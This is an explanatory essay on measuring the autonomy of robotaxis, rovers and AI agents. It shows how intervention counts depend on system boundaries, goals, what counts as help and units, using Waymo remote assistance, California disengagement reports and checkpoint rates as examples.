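A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, but someone in an office may have advised it how to get round a parked lorry. Whether the taxi made its trip without intervention depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system and what the analyst considers help. Every measure of autonomy depends on the boundary, and any measure that counts instances of help or rules help out also depends on how help is defined. METR's rule that an agent must work without human help, for example, depends on both.

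### The staff behind driverless taxis

Companies call this kind of support *remote assistance*. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, distinguishes it from remote driving. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that meets a situation it can't handle, and may also give it new goals or tasks.

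Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software can use or reject the answer it receives.

Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet was giving about 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride got at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. But we can infer little from this limit about how often the cars need help. If a request takes ten seconds, the same staff could answer ten requests on every ride, or they could spend most of their shifts waiting.

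All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in February 2026 refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. One of them, May Mobility, replied that such numbers follow no common standard and could mislead. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile have fallen over time, and that the raw number isn't material because the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Waymo's cars may send a request even when they could confidently proceed, so its requests cover more than the situations in California's definition.

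The staff's authority varies too. Waymo's assistants can suggest a path around an obstacle, and May Mobility's can approve driving choices outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said in February that it had used the tool only in training. In a simple count, advice and remote driving would each be one intervention.

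### The car alone and the car with its staff

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car asked an assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash.

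If the system is only the car, it received incorrect help from outside, but if the system also includes Waymo's staff, it broke the law without outside intervention.

Under the goals-under-uncertainty definition, the car with its staff usually ranks above the car alone, just as a cruise control ranks higher if the system includes the driver. The school bus case may be an exception. If the car would have stayed where it was without an answer from its staff, the car alone could handle a situation that the car with its staff could not, so neither would rank above the other.

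During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in one day. The cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

If the system includes the staff, it also includes this queue. Suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. The staff can help any one car on an ordinary day, but they may be too few when the same event affects hundreds of cars.

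Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. It suggested that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent. If the system is a single car, the other robotaxis are part of its environment, but if the system is the whole fleet, some of its own cars were blocking others.

| Boundary drawn around | The school bus | The power cut |
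|---|---|---|
| One car | Received wrong advice | Sometimes requested help that came late |
| One car and the staff | Failed without intervention | Couldn't always answer its own requests in time |
| The whole fleet and the staff | Failed without intervention | Also blocked some of its own cars |

A customer cares mostly about the car and its staff together, because the service includes both. Someone who wants to know whether the car would cope in a tunnel with no signal should study the car alone.

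### Needed, unneeded and missing help

Antsaklis ranks a system higher if it *needs* less outside intervention to reach its goals. A log of interventions records something else. It includes help that the system could have done without, and leaves out help that it needed but never got. Two imaginary cars show how much this can matter over 1,000 trips each:

| Trips | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| The car needed help and got it | 10 | 20 |
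| The car got help it didn't need | 30 | 0 |
| The car needed help, got none and failed | 5 | 40 |
| Total with an intervention | 40 | 20 |
| Total in which the car needed help | 15 | 60 |

Car A has twice as many interventions, although it needed help only a quarter as often.

Help that a car needs but doesn't request is the hardest kind to count, because the car may not recognise that it has a problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a car drives into a closed lane without requesting advice, the error doesn't raise its intervention rate.

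To find out whether a system needed the help it got, an evaluator has to work out what would have happened without it. One way is to replay the situation in a simulator without the human's answer. Waymo says its software resolves most requests for help by itself, which suggests that many of its cars needed only a few more seconds.

What counts as help also depends on the goals. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The emergency call counts as help if the goal is to run a taxi service, which includes dealing properly with a collision, but not if the goal is only to drive.

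### California's disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public data on intervention came from California. Companies testing self-driving cars there had to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often the autonomous mode had *disengaged*, usually because a test driver took over. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200 miles.

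Baidu's disengagement rate appeared to be lower than Waymo's, but six disengagements are too few to show that it was. A fleet with Waymo's rate would average about eight over Baidu's distance, and would have six or fewer about 30% of the time.

Longer distances wouldn't have solved the other problems. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. Its maker could improve the published rate 20-fold by moving the tests to the suburbs. It could also improve the rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would probably make the tests more dangerous.

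Companies also had some choice about what to report. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition, which covered failures of the technology and cases in which safety required the driver to take over immediately. Somebody at the company had to judge whether safety had required it. Yet California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Since the two state documents differ on what the reports counted, companies may well have interpreted the rule differently too. The rule applied only to testing, so a company with a permit for commercial service didn't have to report disengagements on commercial trips.

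The department dropped the reports in April 2026, saying they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies testing with a driver must now file monthly reports of takeovers prompted by a system failure, along with the cause. They must include every such failure, whatever their simulations predict would have happened, so they can't leave out a takeover because the car would probably have been fine. But the new rule concerns malfunctions, so it may miss cases where a driver takes over because a car in good working order has misread a police officer's signal.

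For driverless cars, companies report *immobilizations*, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. Each report includes how long the car was stopped, what people tried first and how they moved it. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company to list the previous year's immobilizations when it applies to put driverless cars into service.

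Companies have to tell the state what triggers a remote-assistance request and how long a response takes, but they don't have to give the number of requests in any monthly report. If an assistant's advice gets a car moving again, the stop doesn't meet the definition of an immobilization, although the form, a little confusingly, lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as an option.

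### A Mars rover and help in advance

Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so nobody can steer a rover around a rock in real time. Engineers instead send a plan for the rover to carry out. Suppose a rover drives for 30 days and gets a new plan each morning. If the goal is to reach a particular rock by the evening, the plan arrives before the work begins and the rover gets no help during it. If the goal is to reach a crater in 30 days, 29 of the plans arrive while the rover is already working. An analyst could therefore count either no interventions or 29 in the same journey, depending on whether the goal covers one day or all 30.

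If programming, maps and training count as interventions made in advance, no machine can be autonomous, because somebody had to build it. But excluding them completely would make a music box count as highly autonomous.

Antsaklis's definition lets us count help given in advance as a reduction in uncertainty, like the map of gradients for the cruise control. A rover whose plan specifies every turn faces no uncertainty as long as the plan is right, while a rover given only a destination has to find its own way round the rocks. An evaluator could tell them apart by putting a rock on the route after sending the instructions. The first rover would hit it, and the second might avoid it.

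Maps and training both prepare a car before it sets off, but training may be useful in more places. A map of one junction helps only there, and only until the layout changes, while practice at thousands of junctions may also help at one that nobody has mapped. An evaluator can measure how well the car handles unfamiliar places by testing it in locations that appear in neither its maps nor its training data.

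Updates during operation are harder to classify. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. If this information arrives while a car is driving, it counts as help during operation, even though the car didn't request it. One broadcast could replace thousands of confirmation requests, but the cars would still rely on the company to tell them about the outage.

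### Systems that ask for help

Counting interventions can make the worse of two robots look more autonomous. In a hypothetical test, two delivery robots each attempt 100 deliveries, and ten of the addresses have stairs that neither robot can climb. The first robot stops at the stairs and calls a person, who carries the parcel up. It also calls twice when it could have managed alone. The second robot never calls. It tries the stairs and falls, wrecking ten parcels. The first robot has 12 interventions and the second has none.

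Some scales reverse this ranking. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels proposed by the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky. A Level 2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks by itself. A Level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. Similarly, on the SAE scale, a Level 3 car requests a takeover, while the driver of a Level 2 car has to notice the problem.

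Shapira and colleagues rated the AI agents in their experiment at Mirsky's Level 2. The agents readily asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, so they didn't always ask at the right times.

If the goals include failing safely, Antsaklis's definition can give credit for asking for help. Neither robot can deliver a parcel up the stairs unaided, so they tie on that goal. If another goal is never to wreck a parcel, the first robot ranks higher because it achieves that goal and the second doesn't. The trucking company Aurora designs for this kind of goal. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A truck that does so is autonomous with respect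 to staying safe in that situation, but not with respect to delivering its load on time.

An evaluator can describe a system's judgment about when to call for help with two numbers, the share of its calls in which it needed help and the share of cases needing help in which it called. The first robot needed help in 10 of the 12 cases in which it called, or 83%, and it called in all 10 of the cases in which it needed help. The second robot called in none of the cases in which it needed help. A robot that called at every door would also call in 100% of the cases in which it needed help, but it would need help in only 10% of its calls.

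### Checkpoints and the size of a decision

People sometimes intervene because a rule requires it, whether or not the system needs them. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades AI agents for chemistry by the widest cycle of action and feedback they can complete without mandatory human intervention. At Level 2, an agent revises its own calculations, and at Level 3 it also runs physical experiments and learns from the results. If a laboratory requires a chemist to approve every experiment, an agent that could run them alone would seem to belong at Level 2 there. The rule reduces the agent's granted autonomy without changing its capable autonomy.

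An obvious way to measure such rules is

Checkpoint rate = decisions a person must approve / all decisions

Nobody has defined what counts as a single decision. Suppose an agent processes ten invoices, and a manager must approve each payment.

| How the log divides the work | Decisions | Approvals | Checkpoint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision for each invoice | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Five steps for each invoice | 50 | 10 | 20% |
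| Forty clicks for each invoice | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |

The manager has the same control in every row, since no money leaves the company without approval. A software company could make its agent look much more autonomous just by keeping a more detailed log. The number of actions counted may also partly explain Anthropic's finding that people were involved in a smaller share of actions on complex tasks, since those tasks contain more actions.

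The share of consequential actions that need approval would be a more informative measure. For the invoices, this could be the share of payments or the share of the money paid, and both are 100% however finely the log divides the work. Someone still has to decide which actions are consequential, but a reader can check a list of those actions more easily than a count of clicks.

Rates per mile have a similar weakness because they depend on which miles are counted. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. If a fleet makes 100 requests in 10,000 miles, and half of those miles are empty, its rate is one request per 100 miles driven or one per 50 miles with a passenger.

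### What a report of interventions has to state

May Mobility has a point that its figures aren't comparable with those of other companies, but that is a reason to agree on a standard, not to withhold the numbers. To make two reports comparable, each would have to state:

- *The boundary*: whether the system includes remote staff, the company's servers and the other vehicles in the fleet.
- *The period*: when operation started and ended, what people supplied beforehand, and what updates they sent during it.
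- *The goals and conditions*: what the system had to achieve, what counted as failure, and on which roads, in what weather and in how much traffic it worked.
- *The kinds of help*: separate counts for advice, approval, remote control and physical retrieval, and whether the system or a person started each one.
- *The need for help*: how many interventions the system needed, how the evaluator found out, and how often help was late, wrong or missing.
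- *The units*: the raw number of interventions, along with the number of trips, miles, hours or decisions, and a definition of a decision if the report uses one.

Two taxi fleets might both report one intervention per 100 rides, even though one fleet's staff mostly confirm that a traffic light is out while the other's regularly drive stranded cars out of junctions. A city official could see this difference if the fleets also reported what staff did in each intervention.
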